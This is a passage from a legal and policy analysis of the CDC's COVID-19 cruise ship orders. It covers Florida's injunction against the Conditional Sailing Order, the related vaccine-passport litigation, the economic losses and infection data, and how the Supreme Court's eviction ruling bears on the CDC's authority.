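The objection that Part 71 does not contain the required measures applies mainly to the detailed requirements of the Conditional Sailing Order, such as simulated voyages and port agreements. It applies less to the April 2020 extension, which required companies to draw up response plans, and less still to the original March 2020 order, which required little beyond stopping. The original order's 30-day term was also close to the 20-day quarantine of 1892, so the historical argument against it is much weaker than the one against the later extensions.

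The "arriving carrier" problem would have been smaller in March 2020 as well. Ships were coming in from abroad with passengers, some of them infected, and the regulation expressly allows the CDC to detain an arriving ship that "may be" infected. The judge accepted that the agency can temporarily detain a vessel. The government could have defended a short halt as many such detentions at once. In its brief, it described the No Sail Order as having "temporarily paused operations" in the riskiest part of an industry that had already mostly stopped.

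The argument from the list in Section 361 is harder to answer. Forbidding every large ship to take on passengers is not inspection or disinfection, however short the ban. A total ban is harder to defend on this point than the permit system, which at least included testing and sanitation. The major questions doctrine also applies, because a short ban costs less than a long one but relies on the same unprecedented power. The nondelegation argument is aimed at the statute itself, so it would threaten any order that depends on the CDC's broad reading, even one lasting a day.

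A court that followed Judge Merryday's reasoning would probably have struck down the later extensions of the No Sail Order along with the permit system. The outcome for the first 30 days is less certain. The CDC could have held arriving ships for an incubation period under the narrow reading of the statute, but it would have needed the broad reading to stop a ship with no sign of infection from boarding passengers in Miami.

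## Florida's injunction: harm, procedure and the appeal

Florida challenged the Conditional Sailing Order in court, although the order required nothing of the state. The order bound cruise operators, and none of them sued. Before Judge Merryday could block the order, he had to find that it harmed Florida itself and that the harm could not wait for a trial, and he found both. He also ruled that the CDC had probably exceeded its authority and broken the rules on how agencies make and explain their decisions. His injunction made the order voluntary in Florida, but every operator there kept following it.

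### Florida's losses

The CDC argued in *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiff’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* that a state cannot sue the federal government on behalf of its residents, citing a Supreme Court decision of 1923. Florida therefore needed a loss of its own, and it claimed three:

- Unemployment benefits: since the start of the pandemic the state had paid about $20 million to people who had lost cruise industry jobs, compared with less than $500,000 in a normal year.
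- Ports: Florida's ports had lost hundreds of millions of dollars, at least partly because cruises had stopped.
- Sales tax: the state expected to lose about $82 million a year for as long as cruises stayed closed.

The CDC replied that almost every federal policy affects state tax revenue, so a fall in general revenue cannot be enough for a state to sue. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida held that Florida's loss of specific taxes from one industry was enough. The state had also paid the unemployment benefits itself, and its ports are legally subdivisions of the state.

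The CDC had a better argument on causation. In its tax estimate, Florida assumed that cruises would return to 2019 levels once the order was gone. The state had not estimated how many people would book a cruise in a pandemic without federal oversight, or what an outbreak would cost. The CDC added that cruise ship crews are mostly foreign, so a restart might not bring many unemployed Floridians back to work.

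The judge answered that Florida had to show only that the order caused part of the loss. More than 400,000 people had taken cruises abroad since July 2020, which suggested demand. He wrote that lifting the order would do no harm if the companies chose not to sail.

This was enough for standing, but the figures overstate what the order cost Florida. The $20 million covers the whole pandemic, including the months of the No Sail Order. In November 2020, CLIA's members also extended their own suspension to the end of that year. The judge cited a Federal Maritime Commission finding that Florida had lost more than $22 billion and 169,000 jobs, but he attributed those losses to cargo ships as well as cruises. A study that Florida submitted estimated that cruises supported a total of about 159,000 jobs in the state in 2019, so cruises alone can hardly explain the loss of 169,000.

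The CDC also argued that Section 361 protects public health and not state revenue, so Florida was the wrong plaintiff. The judge found that the state's interest only had to fall "arguably" within what the statute protects or regulates. He noted that under 42 CFR 70.2 the CDC must consider a state's health measures before it intervenes, which suggests that the law was written with the expectation that federal quarantine would affect states.

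### The late filing and the need for an injunction

Florida sued more than five months after the CDC issued the order. The CDC argued that a state facing an emergency would not have waited, and that an earlier suit would have let the court decide the whole case before the summer season. Florida replied that the state and the industry had relied on the CDC's assurances that cruises would soon resume, until the instructions of 2 April, six days before the suit, convinced them otherwise. The judge accepted this explanation.

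Courts seldom treat a financial loss as irreparable, because a plaintiff can usually recover the money at the end of a case. Florida could not, because the federal government is immune from damages in suits under the Administrative Procedure Act. The CDC objected that on this reasoning any loss, however small, would justify an injunction. It calculated that the $82 million at issue was about 0.085% of the governor's proposed $96.6 billion budget. The judge replied that by the same logic a loss of a billion dollars would be insignificant to the federal government. He also took seriously the cruise companies' threats to leave Florida, which could have made the losses permanent.

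The CDC said that Florida was only guessing that cruises would stay closed, since operators now had their instructions and could sail by mid-summer. The judge doubted this and expected most ships to miss the whole summer. In March the CDC's director had been unable to give a Senate committee a schedule for Phase 2, and had said that other departments were involved in the decision. *Norwegian Cruise Line Holdings Ltd et al v. Rivkees, M.D* (Williams, 2021), a ruling in a related case, reported that only four ships had begun carrying paying passengers from Florida by 8 August. The judge's forecast was therefore about right for all but those four.

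Finally, the judge had to weigh Florida's losses against the risk to public health. Misrahi points out that Florida had submitted no evidence from any public health expert, not even from its own health department. The judge relied instead on the fall in infections, the safe reopening of other venues and the vaccination rate, which had reached 53% of American adults by 11 June. The CDC had used its own model to estimate that vaccinating half the passengers would reduce the risk of their bringing the virus on board by only 62.8%. He gave this estimate little weight because the agency had not published the model or its methods.

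The judge had good reason to ask for the model, but infections did not keep falling. On 7 August the CDC reported 23,903 new cases in Florida, the state's highest daily count of the pandemic up to then, as the Delta variant spread. The surge shows how risky it was to base a ruling on a few weeks of falling infections, though it does not show that cruises contributed. He had allowed for this risk by offering either side a hearing within 24 hours if circumstances materially changed.

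### Was the order arbitrary?

In Count II of its complaint, Florida alleged that the CDC had acted arbitrarily and capriciously. A court reviewing such a claim considers only the reasons the agency gave when it acted, and the CDC had acted on 30 October 2020. Several of Florida's objections failed under that rule because they concerned later events.

| Objection | Judge Merryday's finding |
|---|---|
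| The CDC ignored the coming vaccines | Not arbitrary: it was uncertain in October 2020 whether they would work and win approval |
| It relied on old data | More persuasive, but unclear: the order also cited newer studies and October test results |
| It let Americans take cruises abroad | Seemingly inconsistent, but not arbitrary: an agency need not solve every problem at once |
| It took an "all-or-nothing" approach | Unpersuasive: the order set out a phased return, and its slow execution was a separate complaint |
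| It treated other industries more leniently | No finding on this claim, but he counted it against the CDC when weighing the public interest |
| Its requirements were vague and kept changing | Probably arbitrary |
| It dismissed state and local health measures | Arbitrary |

The judge cited the CDC's power to add duties through technical instructions, and the instructions it kept issuing, as evidence that its requirements were vague and changing. Most of these instructions dated from the spring of 2021, so he was using later events against the CDC after ruling them out for Florida's other arguments. But the objection does not depend on those instructions, because the order itself let the CDC add requirements.

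Under 42 CFR 70.2, the CDC must find state and local measures insufficient before imposing its own. The CDC had declared all such measures inadequate because cruise ships travel beyond any one state's borders. The judge noted that on this reasoning even state rules stricter than the CDC's would count as insufficient. He found that the agency had not evaluated any state's measures.

The CDC replied that Florida had not named any adequate measures, and its Maritime Unit later told the appeals court that Florida appeared to have no COVID-19 rules for cruise ships. A proper assessment might therefore have led to the same conclusion, as the judge acknowledged in a footnote. The rules on ships arriving from abroad do not require a finding about state measures, so this mistake undermined only part of the order's legal basis. The No Sail Order of March 2020 had the same weakness.

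Count III accused the CDC of unreasonable delay. A court can order an agency to speed up only if the law requires the agency to take a specific action, and the CDC said no law required it to reopen cruises by any date. It added that the 5 May instructions had made the claim moot. The judge called the move from Phase 1 to Phase 2 "glacial" but did not decide the claim, which Florida had given only a few lines in its motion.

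His conclusions on these two counts are hard to reconcile. He first wrote that Florida's chances on both were unclear, but a few pages later he wrote that the order "is arbitrary and capricious". In his closing summary he found only that Florida would probably win at least one of its procedural claims.

### Licence or rule?

The clearest of those claims was Count IV, that the CDC should have published a proposed rule and answered the public's comments. The CDC argued first that it had issued an "order", not a rule, and that orders do not need notice and comment. It reasoned that free pratique is a permission, that the Administrative Procedure Act classes a permission as a licence, and that an agency issues an order when it sets conditions on a licence.

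The judge wrote that if the Conditional Sailing Order "reads like a rule, is filed like a rule", and has the consequences of one, "it's probably a rule". He noted that it applied to a whole class of ships, governed their future conduct and created new duties backed by criminal penalties. A ship's operator could not avoid those duties by asking for an individual decision.

He also reasoned that the CDC must have known this, since it had asked for comments and had accepted that the order, if it was a rule, was a major one. That inference is less convincing, because an agency may ask for comments to get information. If courts treat the request as an admission, agencies have a reason not to ask.

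The CDC's second argument was that it had "good cause" to skip notice and comment. The exception applies when that procedure would be impracticable or contrary to the public interest, and courts apply it narrowly. They have accepted it for aviation security after the September 2001 attacks and for helicopter safety after a series of fatal crashes. The CDC said it could not let cruises resume normal operations on 30 October without endangering the public.

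The judge gave three reasons for rejecting this:

1. By October the pandemic was no longer a sudden emergency. Cruises had been shut down for more than seven months, and an agency cannot create an emergency by its own delay.
2. The CDC had asked for comments in July, so it had had time to propose a rule.
3. The order was meant to reopen cruises. It accepted more risk than the ban it replaced, so he did not think the emergency could justify skipping the procedure.

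The third reason is the weakest, because the CDC was trying to prevent the danger of unrestricted sailing, which would have been legal once the ban expired. The first two are stronger, because the agency could have proposed a rule during the summer or extended the No Sail Order while it took comments. The White House had ruled out a longer extension, but Florida was not responsible for that conflict within the government.

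The ruling was also more favourable to the original ban than to its successor. The judge wrote that the CDC might have been justified in claiming good cause for the first No Sail Order, and perhaps for one of its extensions. In an emergency, an agency can therefore skip the procedure at first, but it should start a normal rulemaking if it wants its measures to last.

Finally, the CDC argued that it had in effect held a consultation, since its request for information had drawn about 13,000 comments. An agency does not have to answer every comment, but it must respond to the significant ones. In the order, the CDC summarized some of the subjects raised and said it had "carefully considered" the responses, but it answered none of them. It added that it based its decisions on science "and not on public opinion". The request had also not mentioned the agency's legal authority or described the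 permit system, so cruise companies and ports could not have commented on the system's main features.

The CDC argued that any such mistake was harmless because it had been in contact with Florida and the industry for months. The judge dismissed these exchanges as "an extended monologue". A formal proposal might have made a difference, because companies could have told the CDC before the order took effect that hospitals would not guarantee beds. The CDC did not concede that point until April 2021.

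### The injunction and the appeal

The judge granted the injunction on 18 June 2021, for ships "arriving in, within, or departing from" a port in Florida. The CDC had argued that a court should not give Florida more than it needed to repair its own injury, and the judge kept to that limit. Alaska and Texas had asked to join the case, but he had not yet ruled on their requests, and the CDC's order stayed in force in both states.

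The judge delayed the injunction's effect until 18 July. The CDC had until 2 July to propose a narrower injunction that would let ships sail soon and keep the agency within its powers as he had defined them. It had to support any proposal with current evidence and disclose its data, its methods and the names of its scientists. He also sent the parties back to mediation, which had already failed once.

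On 6 July the CDC appealed and asked for a stay of the injunction. Judge Merryday refused the stay, but a three-judge panel of the Eleventh Circuit granted it on 17 July, the day before the injunction was due to take effect. One judge dissented, and the court promised written opinions.

Six days later the court withdrew the stay on its own initiative, so the injunction took effect on 23 July. The court said only that the CDC had not shown it was entitled to a stay, and it never published the opinions. Larry Gostin, a professor of health law at Georgetown University, told the press that the reversal lacked transparency.

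*AG Moody Wins Legal Battle on Cruise Industry Lockdown* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2022) says Florida fought the CDC "all the way to the Supreme Court" but gives no details. Misrahi's account of the appeal mentions no Supreme Court ruling. The Eleventh Circuit gave Florida what it wanted on 23 July, so the state would have had little left to ask for after that.

### Voluntary compliance and the end of the case

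On the day the injunction took effect, the CDC told the cruise companies in a letter that its order was now only a recommendation in Florida. It asked them to say by 26 July whether they would follow the order anyway, and warned that it would list ships as "Gray" if their operators declined. It also reminded the companies that the injunction did not affect their duty to report illness on board and accept sanitary inspections.

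Florida responded the next day with an emergency motion to hold the CDC in contempt of court, arguing that the letter was coercive. The CDC answered that the injunction did not stop companies from following its advice. Judge Merryday put off a decision because he thought Florida was complaining of a breach that had not happened and might never happen. Florida could return to court if the CDC punished or harassed a company for declining to follow the advice, but no company declined.

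The case ended without a trial. The appeals court closed the CDC's appeal on 18 January 2022, three days after the order lapsed nationwide. On 10 February the Florida Attorney General's Office declared victory and said it was dropping the suit. It credited its "relentless legal efforts" with the order's expiry and said the order had "shuttered the industry". Both claims are overstated, because the CDC had announced in October that it would move to a voluntary programme when the order lapsed, and by then 53 ships held certificates to sail.

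Florida's injunction kept the CDC from enforcing its order in the country's busiest cruise state for almost six months, from 23 July 2021 to 15 January 2022. The CDC also left Florida's ports out of the October extension. A company sailing from Florida could have refused to follow the order without risking a fine or its right to sail.

But Florida did not get a final judgment that the order was unlawful, or any money for its losses. It also did not get a precedent that other courts must follow, because Judge Merryday's ruling was a trial court's preliminary view and the Eleventh Circuit gave no reasons for letting it stand. The injunction changed what the CDC could enforce, but there is little sign that ships in Florida operated differently because of it.

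### Florida's ban on requiring proof of vaccination

While Florida was suing to free cruise lines from federal rules, it barred businesses in the state from requiring customers to document that they were vaccinated. From 1 July 2021, a business could be fined up to $5,000 for each violation. The law's supporters wanted to protect medical privacy and prevent discrimination, including against minority groups with lower vaccination rates.

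The CDC argued in court that Florida's law was helping to cause the state's own losses by making the vaccination shortcut harder to use. Judge Merryday disagreed because the law did not explicitly apply to federal regulation and passengers could still volunteer their vaccination status.

That did not help Norwegian, which had promised its customers that everyone on board would be vaccinated. In May its chief executive, Frank Del Rio, had blamed the "disjointed guidelines from the CDC" for the delay in restarting, and Judge Merryday quoted him in support of Florida's case. In July the company told the Eleventh Circuit that it supported the CDC's order and that Florida was now the main obstacle to restarting.

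Norwegian sued the state's surgeon general on 13 July. It planned to resume sailing from Florida on 15 August with the Norwegian Gem, and more than 1,200 passengers had booked. If each request for proof counted as a separate violation, one voyage could have cost the company over $6 million in fines.

Judge Kathleen Williams blocked the law for Norwegian on 8 August. She held that it probably violated freedom of speech, because a business could still demand a negative test or other medical documents but not proof of vaccination. She also found that it probably placed an excessive burden on trade between states and with foreign countries. Norwegian also argued that the CDC's order overrode the state law, but by then the order was only a recommendation in Florida, and she did not base her decision on that argument.

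Other cruise companies had found ways to operate under the law. Carnival limited unvaccinated passengers to 5% of those on board, while MSC set no fixed limit. Lines could require unvaccinated passengers to buy travel insurance, pay for extra tests and stay out of some venues. These policies weaken Norwegian's claim that it had to choose between breaking the law and leaving Florida, although none of them could guarantee a fully vaccinated ship.

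The Eleventh Circuit overturned Judge Williams's injunction on 6 October 2022, by two votes to one, according to ABA Journal's *Florida can ban businesses from requiring proof of COVID-19 vaccination*. Pryor (2022) wrote for the majority in *Norwegian Cruise Line Holdings Ltd v. State Surgeon General* that the law regulated how businesses treat their customers and affected speech only incidentally, and that the law's burden on trade did not exceed the benefit of protecting Floridians from discrimination and invasions of privacy. The ruling gave Florida a reasoned appeals court opinion in its favour, which it never got in its case against the CDC.

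By then the dispute had lost most of its practical importance. Norwegian had told the court two days earlier that the appeal was moot because the company no longer required proof of vaccination, as WUSF (2022) reported. In December the majority rejected that argument in a second opinion, Pryor (2022), in *Norwegian Cruise Line Holdings Ltd v. State Surgeon General*, because the company could bring the requirement back and still wanted to keep its injunction. Judge Robin Rosenbaum dissented, pointing out that Norwegian had already asked the trial court to lift the injunction and that Florida could have won nothing more on appeal.

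## What the shutdown cost and whether it prevented disease

The shutdown cost cruise companies and the places that depend on them tens of billions of dollars. It almost certainly prevented infections, but nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many. The CDC's No Sail Order caused these effects only to the extent that ships would have sailed without it. That extent is hard to estimate because the companies had suspended cruises themselves, and the pandemic had closed foreign ports and put off customers.

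### The companies' losses

Carnival, the largest cruise company, made a profit of about $3 billion in 2019 and lost $4.4 billion in the second quarter of 2020, according to PowerShips' *Cruise Ships 2020* (2021). Fortune (2021) reported that Carnival's losses from the pandemic had reached $10.2 billion by the end of November. Carnival raised $19 billion in debt and equity to get through the year. Its competitors also took out loans and sold ships and shares.

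Of the $2.9 billion that Carnival lost in the third quarter, $0.9 billion was impairment, a reduction in the recorded value of its assets rather than money spent (Carnival Corporation, 2020). The company was also getting rid of 18 older, less efficient ships. These made up about 12% of its capacity but had earned only 3% of its operating income in 2019, so it might well have retired some of them within a few years anyway.

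The losses were also worldwide. Carnival stopped all its brands, including Costa in Italy and AIDA in Germany. The CDC had no power to stop their European cruises, so the American order can't explain why those ships were idle. Costa resumed on 6 September 2020, and AIDA followed.

In January 2021 Carnival Corporation (2021) reported that bookings for the first half of 2022 were ahead of those for 2019, although it had hardly advertised. People clearly still wanted to go on cruises, but they were booking a year or more ahead, so the bookings are weak evidence of how many would have boarded a ship in the summer of 2020, before there was a vaccine.

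### Jobs and ports

The most detailed figures on the wider economy come from Fact Finding 30, an inquiry that the Federal Maritime Commission opened in April 2020 under Commissioner Louis Sola. Before the pandemic, cruises supported about 436,000 US jobs and generated more than $25 billion a year in direct spending, according to the Federal Maritime Commission (2022). The job figure includes jobs at suppliers and at businesses where cruise workers spend their wages.

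Dennis, Nolan and colleagues (2026), in *From Shutdown to Smooth Sailing*, put the loss over the 12 months after March 2020 at $39 billion in economic activity and about 301,000 jobs, or roughly seven in ten. CLIA's members announced their suspension a day before the No Sail Order, although Dennis and colleagues, who are lawyers at the firm Holland & Knight, write that the order triggered the suspension that caused these losses. The $39 billion probably also overstates the loss to the country, because some people who could not take a cruise spent the money on something else, though that spending did little to help port towns.

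The regional losses are hard to assign to one cause. By September 2020 Florida had lost $3.2 billion in economic activity and 49,500 jobs, according to Sola's report on the state, which MercoPress (2020) summarized. The CDC's order was an obstacle to cruises from Miami to the Bahamas, but those cruises also needed the Bahamas to be open.

The order may have made little difference in Alaska. Most of the state's cruise ships would have stayed away without it, because Canada, a required stop for foreign ships on the route from Seattle, was closed to them. Statistics Canada's *Cruise ship tourism in Canada, 2025* (2026) reports that passenger numbers in Canada fell from 1.45 million in 2019 to 715 in 2020 and 1,337 in 2021. Alaska lost its whole 2020 season, which the cruise industry had expected to bring in $1.24 billion and 22,000 jobs, according to gCaptain's *Alaska’s Lost Cruise Season is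 Costing the State Bigly* (2020).

The clearest cost of the CDC's rules came in the first half of 2021, under the Conditional Sailing Order. For most of 2020, closed foreign ports or CLIA's own suspension would have kept many ships idle even if the CDC had not acted. By January 2021 that suspension had ended, ships were carrying passengers in Europe and vaccines were arriving, but no large ship could carry paying passengers from a US port until late June.

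Sola said in the Federal Maritime Commission's *Fact Finding 30 Final Report Released* that he hoped "to never see another no sail or conditional sail order issued." His task was to study the pandemic's effects on the industry and ways to reduce them, and it did not include weighing those effects against the illness that the orders prevented.

### Loans and compensation

The large cruise companies could not borrow from the federal government's main loan programme for big businesses, so they had to borrow from private investors instead. The CARES Act, the relief law Congress passed in March 2020, reserved the government loans for companies that were organized in the United States and had most of their employees there. Carnival was incorporated in Panama, Royal Caribbean in Liberia and Norwegian in Bermuda. Reincorporating in Florida might not have helped, because most of their crew members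 are foreign.

The CDC's orders offered no compensation for the halt, and they made operators pay for their crews' care and journeys home.

The Federal Maritime Commission gave smaller operators some relief, but not public money. An operator that sells cruises from US ports must post a bond or similar security so that customers can get refunds if it fails to sail. The security had to equal 110% of the most the operator had recently held in customer payments for future cruises, up to a cap of $32 million. This tied up cash that small operators needed to survive, according to Dennis and colleagues. In July 2020 the Commission let them apply to base the security on the payments they currently held, which were much lower.

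Customers also had trouble getting refunds, because companies' policies differed and their deadlines were often unclear. A rule issued in March 2022, two years after the first cancellations, gives cruise lines 180 days to refund everything a passenger has paid them for a cancelled cruise.

### Why there is no good estimate of the infections prevented

In July 2020 the CDC asked the public how many deaths and illnesses its proposed precautions on cruise ships would avert, and how that compared with their cost. It was the right question, but a hard one to answer even for a specialist. To estimate what the No Sail Order prevented, a researcher would have to know:

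- how many ships would have sailed without it, and how full
- how often an infected person would have boarded
- how far the virus would have spread on board, given the precautions that the lines would have taken
- how many people the passengers and crew would have infected on land
- how many of the same people would have caught the virus at home

The outbreaks of 2020 give only a rough idea of how far the virus spread on board. *A review of COVID-19 transmission dynamics and clinical outcomes on cruise ships* (Willebrand, Pischel and colleagues, 2022) collected reports of 104 voyages with at least one case between January and October 2020. On the median voyage, 0.2% of the people on board were known to have caught the virus. The mean was 3.7%, because a few ships had very large outbreaks. At least one person died on about a quarter of the voyages.

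These figures are probably too low for the voyages in the review, since most ships tested few people. On the six voyages where everyone was tested, the median share infected was 37%. But ships with large outbreaks were more likely to test everyone, and the review leaves out voyages on which nobody fell ill, so neither the 37% nor the earlier figures represent a typical cruise.

Precautions would have reduced the spread. *Cruise ship travel in the era of COVID-19* (Guagliardo, Prasad and colleagues, 2021), a study by CDC staff, modelled four of them. On a seven-day cruise, carrying fewer people reduced infections by 43% to 49%, and testing passengers and crew reduced them by 42% to 43%. All four measures together cut transmission by 80%, but no combination stopped it. The results for two-week cruises were similar. The review article *Travel in the Time of COVID* presents these modelled results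 as if they came from actual cruises.

### Cruises in Europe

Cruises resumed earlier in Europe than in the United States. There was an outbreak on the Roald Amundsen in Norway in the summer of 2020, but later results were much better. Officials at one Greek port recorded 29 cases among 119,930 cruise passengers between May and December 2021, or about one in 4,000, according to *Re-Starting the Cruise Sector during the COVID-19 Pandemic in Greece* (Anagnostopoulos, Kourentis and colleagues, 2022). However, ships stay in port for only a day or so, and port officials don't learn about passengers who fall ill after they get home.

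*Interventional Study of Nonpharmaceutical Measures to Prevent COVID-19 Aboard Cruise Ships* (Mouchtouri et al., 2024) compared the risk of infection on 11 ships with the risk in the general population of European countries from July to November 2021. Nearly everyone on the ships had been vaccinated. On nine ships, passengers had to wear masks and keep their distance, and their risk was about a twentieth of the risk on land. On the two ships without these rules, it was about three quarters of the risk on land, a difference small enough to be due to chance. No one on the ships died or became severely ill.

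This is encouraging, but the comparison is loose. Only 66% of the general population was vaccinated, and it was not screened for infection before travelling, as the passengers were. Mouchtouri and colleagues could not check how well passengers followed the rules, and the ships without masks also had buffets. The study reports no outbreaks, but one voyage had 15 cases, and in 2020 the CDC had counted a single case as an outbreak.

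The European results suggest that cruises could be fairly safe with vaccines, tests and masks. They can't show that the 2020 ban was unnecessary, because vaccines weren't available until December of that year.

### Cruises under the Conditional Sailing Order

The CDC counted 1,359 confirmed Covid cases between 26 June and 21 October 2021 on ships that followed its order. It also counted 49 hospitalizations and 38 medical evacuations, which include people with Covid-like symptoms but no confirmed infection. CLIA gave a "ballpark estimate" of 600,000 passengers for roughly the same period, according to Travel Weekly's *Among 600,000 cruise passengers, CDC reports 1,359 Covid cases*. That makes 227 cases per 100,000 passengers. Because the 1,359 cases include crew, the passenger rate was lower, at least for cases found on board.

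On land in the United States, new cases rose from 19,000 a day at the start of July to more than 150,000 a day at the end of August. In a population of about 330 million, that is a rise from 40 to almost 320 per 100,000 people per week. If the average cruise lasted about a week, the rate on ships was within that range.

But this doesn't mean a ship was as safe as a town. At least 95% of the people on most of these ships were vaccinated, and the lines turned away passengers who tested positive at the pier, so one would expect a rate well below the one on land. However, ships tested more than towns did, so they found more of their mild cases. Royal Caribbean reported a much lower rate for its own ships, 150 cases among half a million passengers, but that count included cruises abroad.

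Individual ships still had long outbreaks. One had 105 cases over four voyages, though all the crew and about 97% of the passengers were vaccinated. On another ship, a vaccinated passenger tested negative three days before boarding. The passenger had symptoms when boarding but denied them, and died three days later. The cruise line identified more than 30 of the passenger's close contacts.

### The Omicron wave

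When Omicron arrived, cases reported by ships in US waters rose from 162 in the first two weeks of December 2021 to 5,013 between 15 and 29 December (Fortune, 2022). By 4 January, 97 of the 110 ships the CDC was tracking had reported a case in the previous week, including every ship carrying passengers, according to The Maritime Executive's *Every US-Based Cruise Ship With Passengers Has Reported COVID-19 Cases* (2022). The CDC warned that the chance of catching the virus on a cruise was "very high", even for people who had received a booster.

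CLIA replied that cases had increased far less on ships than on land, according to Seatrade Cruise News. That was bound to be true in absolute numbers, since few Americans were on a cruise, but it cannot be right as a rate of growth. Cases on ships had risen about thirtyfold in two weeks. A similar rise on land would have meant at least three million new cases a day, which the country never recorded.

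Vaccination, testing and permits could not keep the highly contagious Omicron variant off the ships, yet the CDC let its order lapse on 15 January, in the middle of the wave. In March 2020 it had stopped the whole industry when it knew of fewer than 1,000 cases on ships. The two situations differed in how ill people became and whether hospitals could cope. The typical outbreak now affected about 1% of the people on board, and most of them had been vaccinated. Much of the purpose of the 2020 order was to spare overstretched hospitals, and a count of infections prevented does not measure that.

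There is also less evidence from this point on. Members of Congress warned in a letter from the Office of Rep. Matsui (2022) that ships could stop reporting their cases once the order expired.

### A rough calculation

Even a crude estimate shows how much depends on what the companies would have done without the order. The number of infections on board is

voyages × share of voyages with the virus on board × people on board × share of them infected.

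Suppose that 120 ships, about as many as landed passengers in the spring of 2020, had each made one cruise a week for the 33 weeks of the No Sail Order. That is 3,960 voyages. Suppose also that each ship carried 3,000 passengers and crew, that half the voyages had the virus on board, and that 3.7% of the people on those voyages caught it, the mean in Willebrand and colleagues' review. The result is

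3,960 × 0.5 × 3,000 × 0.037 ≈ 220,000 infections.

The table compares this with two other possibilities. The deaths assume that 1.3% of those infected would have died, as on the Diamond Princess.

| What would have happened without the order | Infections on board | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| All ships sail without precautions | 220,000 | 2,800 |
| All ships sail with precautions that cut infections by 80% | 44,000 | 560 |
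| CLIA's members stay in port and the other 5% of ships sail without precautions | 11,000 | 140 |

The highest estimate is 20 times the lowest only because they assume different numbers of ships would have sailed. The top row is hard to believe because so many ports were closed and the lines would have taken at least some precautions. I guess the truth is nearer the bottom row, since CLIA's members had promised not to sail for most of the period. But they might not have kept renewing that promise if they hadn't expected the CDC to keep its ban in place.

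Using the median share infected (0.2%) instead of the mean lowers the top row to about 12,000. The mean is the right choice for a total because a few large outbreaks account for most of the cases, but most of those outbreaks happened early and caught the ships unprepared. Some of the people counted would have caught the virus at home anyway, perhaps 8,000 at the rate of recorded US cases in 2020. The calculation also leaves out people whom passengers would have infected after the cruise, and including them could add a great deal to all three rows.

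The cost of the order also depends on how much of the fleet would have stayed in port without it. If 95% would have, the order caused only about 5% of the losses. It is therefore unfair to blame the order for the whole $39 billion while crediting it with preventing only the 140 deaths in the bottom row.

If the $39 billion was spread evenly over the year, about $25 billion fell within the 33 weeks. That is roughly $9 million for each death prevented, whether the whole fleet would have sailed without precautions or only 5% of it. If the whole fleet would have sailed with good precautions, the figure is about $45 million. When US agencies assessed new rules at the time, they valued preventing one death at around $11 million. On these numbers, whether the order was worth its cost depends more on how well the lines could have protected the people aboard than on how many ships would have sailed.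 The order would look better if the estimate included infections on land or excluded losses that other spending replaced.

### The recovery

By January 2022 more than 75% of the ocean-going capacity of CLIA's members was back in service, and CLIA expected nearly all of it to return by August, according to *Cruise Industry Report Underscores Pandemic's Far-Reaching Impact* (Schuler, 2022). Canada had more cruise passengers in 2023 than in 2019.

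The shutdown did not do lasting damage to the demand for cruises. Worldwide, 34.6 million people took a cruise in 2024 and a record 37.2 million did in 2025, according to CLIA figures cited in Humphreys's *Demand for cruising hits historic high, says new CLIA report*. The 2025 figure is 25% above the 29.7 million of 2019.

Dennis and colleagues go further and write that the industry has "surpassed every pre-pandemic benchmark". Their own figures don't support this for jobs, since they give 436,000 US jobs for 2019 and 333,000 for 2024, although the two estimates may not use the same method. Passenger numbers are also lower than the earlier trend would suggest. They grew by about 5.6% a year from 2016 to 2019, and at that pace would have reached some 41 million in 2025. Growth might have slowed without a pandemic, but the industry has not clearly recovered in full.

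## Could the CDC stop the industry again?

The CDC could probably still hold a ship with infected people on board. It would have trouble defending in court another halt of the whole industry, because the Supreme Court also read Section 361 narrowly in an August 2021 case about evictions. No court appears to have decided since how that reading applies to cruise ships. A short halt might still end before a judge could stop it.

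### The Supreme Court's ruling on evictions

In March 2020 Congress banned evictions for 120 days from homes with federal support. After that ban expired in July, the CDC used Section 361 to impose a wider one, covering rented homes nationwide. It extended the ban several times, let it lapse on 31 July 2021, and brought it back three days later for counties with high transmission. A trial court had already ruled against the ban in a case brought by property managers and estate agents' associations from Alabama and Georgia, but had suspended its judgment during the appeal. On 26 August the Supreme Court let that judgment take effect in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), and the majority found the challengers "virtually certain" to win.

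The Supreme Court majority read Section 361 much as Judge Merryday did, but a little more loosely. It treated the list in the section's second sentence as examples of the kinds of measures Congress had in mind. The court wrote that these measures all work by "identifying, isolating, and destroying the disease itself". An eviction ban works much less directly, by keeping tenants from being evicted and possibly moving to another state while infected. On the majority's reading, a measure missing from the list can still be lawful, provided that it acts on the disease about as directly as the listed measures do.

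Holding a ship with infected people on board passes this test easily, because it isolates the disease. Forbidding a ship with no infected people on board to pick up passengers in Miami is harder to justify. The CDC would have to argue that a passenger may bring the virus aboard, that it will spread during the cruise, and that people will then carry it home to other states. This is a forecast, like the one about tenants, but it has fewer doubtful steps, because a cruise ship takes its passengers across a border and back on every trip, while an evicted tenant may never leave the state.

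Two of the majority's other objections are also weaker against a cruise ban. The majority thought the CDC had intruded on matters that belong to the states, which a ban on foreign voyages would not do. It also objected to the scale of the eviction ban, which covered at least 80% of the country and between 6 and 17 million tenants at risk of eviction. Congress had set aside nearly $50 billion in rental aid. Direct spending from cruises was about half that, at about $25 billion a year, but a court could easily find it large enough to require clear authorization from Congress.

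The Supreme Court also wrote that no earlier regulation under Section 361 had approached the size or scope of the eviction ban. By then the CDC had kept large cruise ships from carrying paying passengers for 15 months. The majority did not mention the cruise orders, so the justices may have thought them minor or overlooked them.

The ban on small turtles, the precedent to which Judge Merryday gave little weight, is more helpful to the CDC. The Supreme Court cited it as an example of what regulations under Section 361 normally do. But small turtles are known carriers of salmonella, whereas in March 2020 the CDC knew of infections on only a few ships. The comparison would have been stronger by September, after outbreaks on most of the fleet.

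Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, joined by two colleagues. He read the second sentence as adding to the CDC's powers by letting it act on private property. He quoted a drafter of the 1944 law, who had told Congress that the sentence was meant to "expressly authorize" inspections and other steps needed to enforce quarantine. That testimony is good evidence for the CDC's reading. Breyer also argued that quarantine, which the statute plainly allows, restricts people more than a limit on evictions does.

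The ruling also weakens the argument that Congress approved the cruise permit system through the Alaska Tourism Restoration Act. In December 2020, Congress had extended the CDC's eviction ban by a month in a law that named Section 361. Breyer took this as a sign that Congress accepted the CDC's reading of that section. The majority mentioned the extension but did not draw that conclusion. The Alaska law is weaker evidence of approval, because it only made an exemption depend on a CDC certificate.

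### How long an unlawful halt could last

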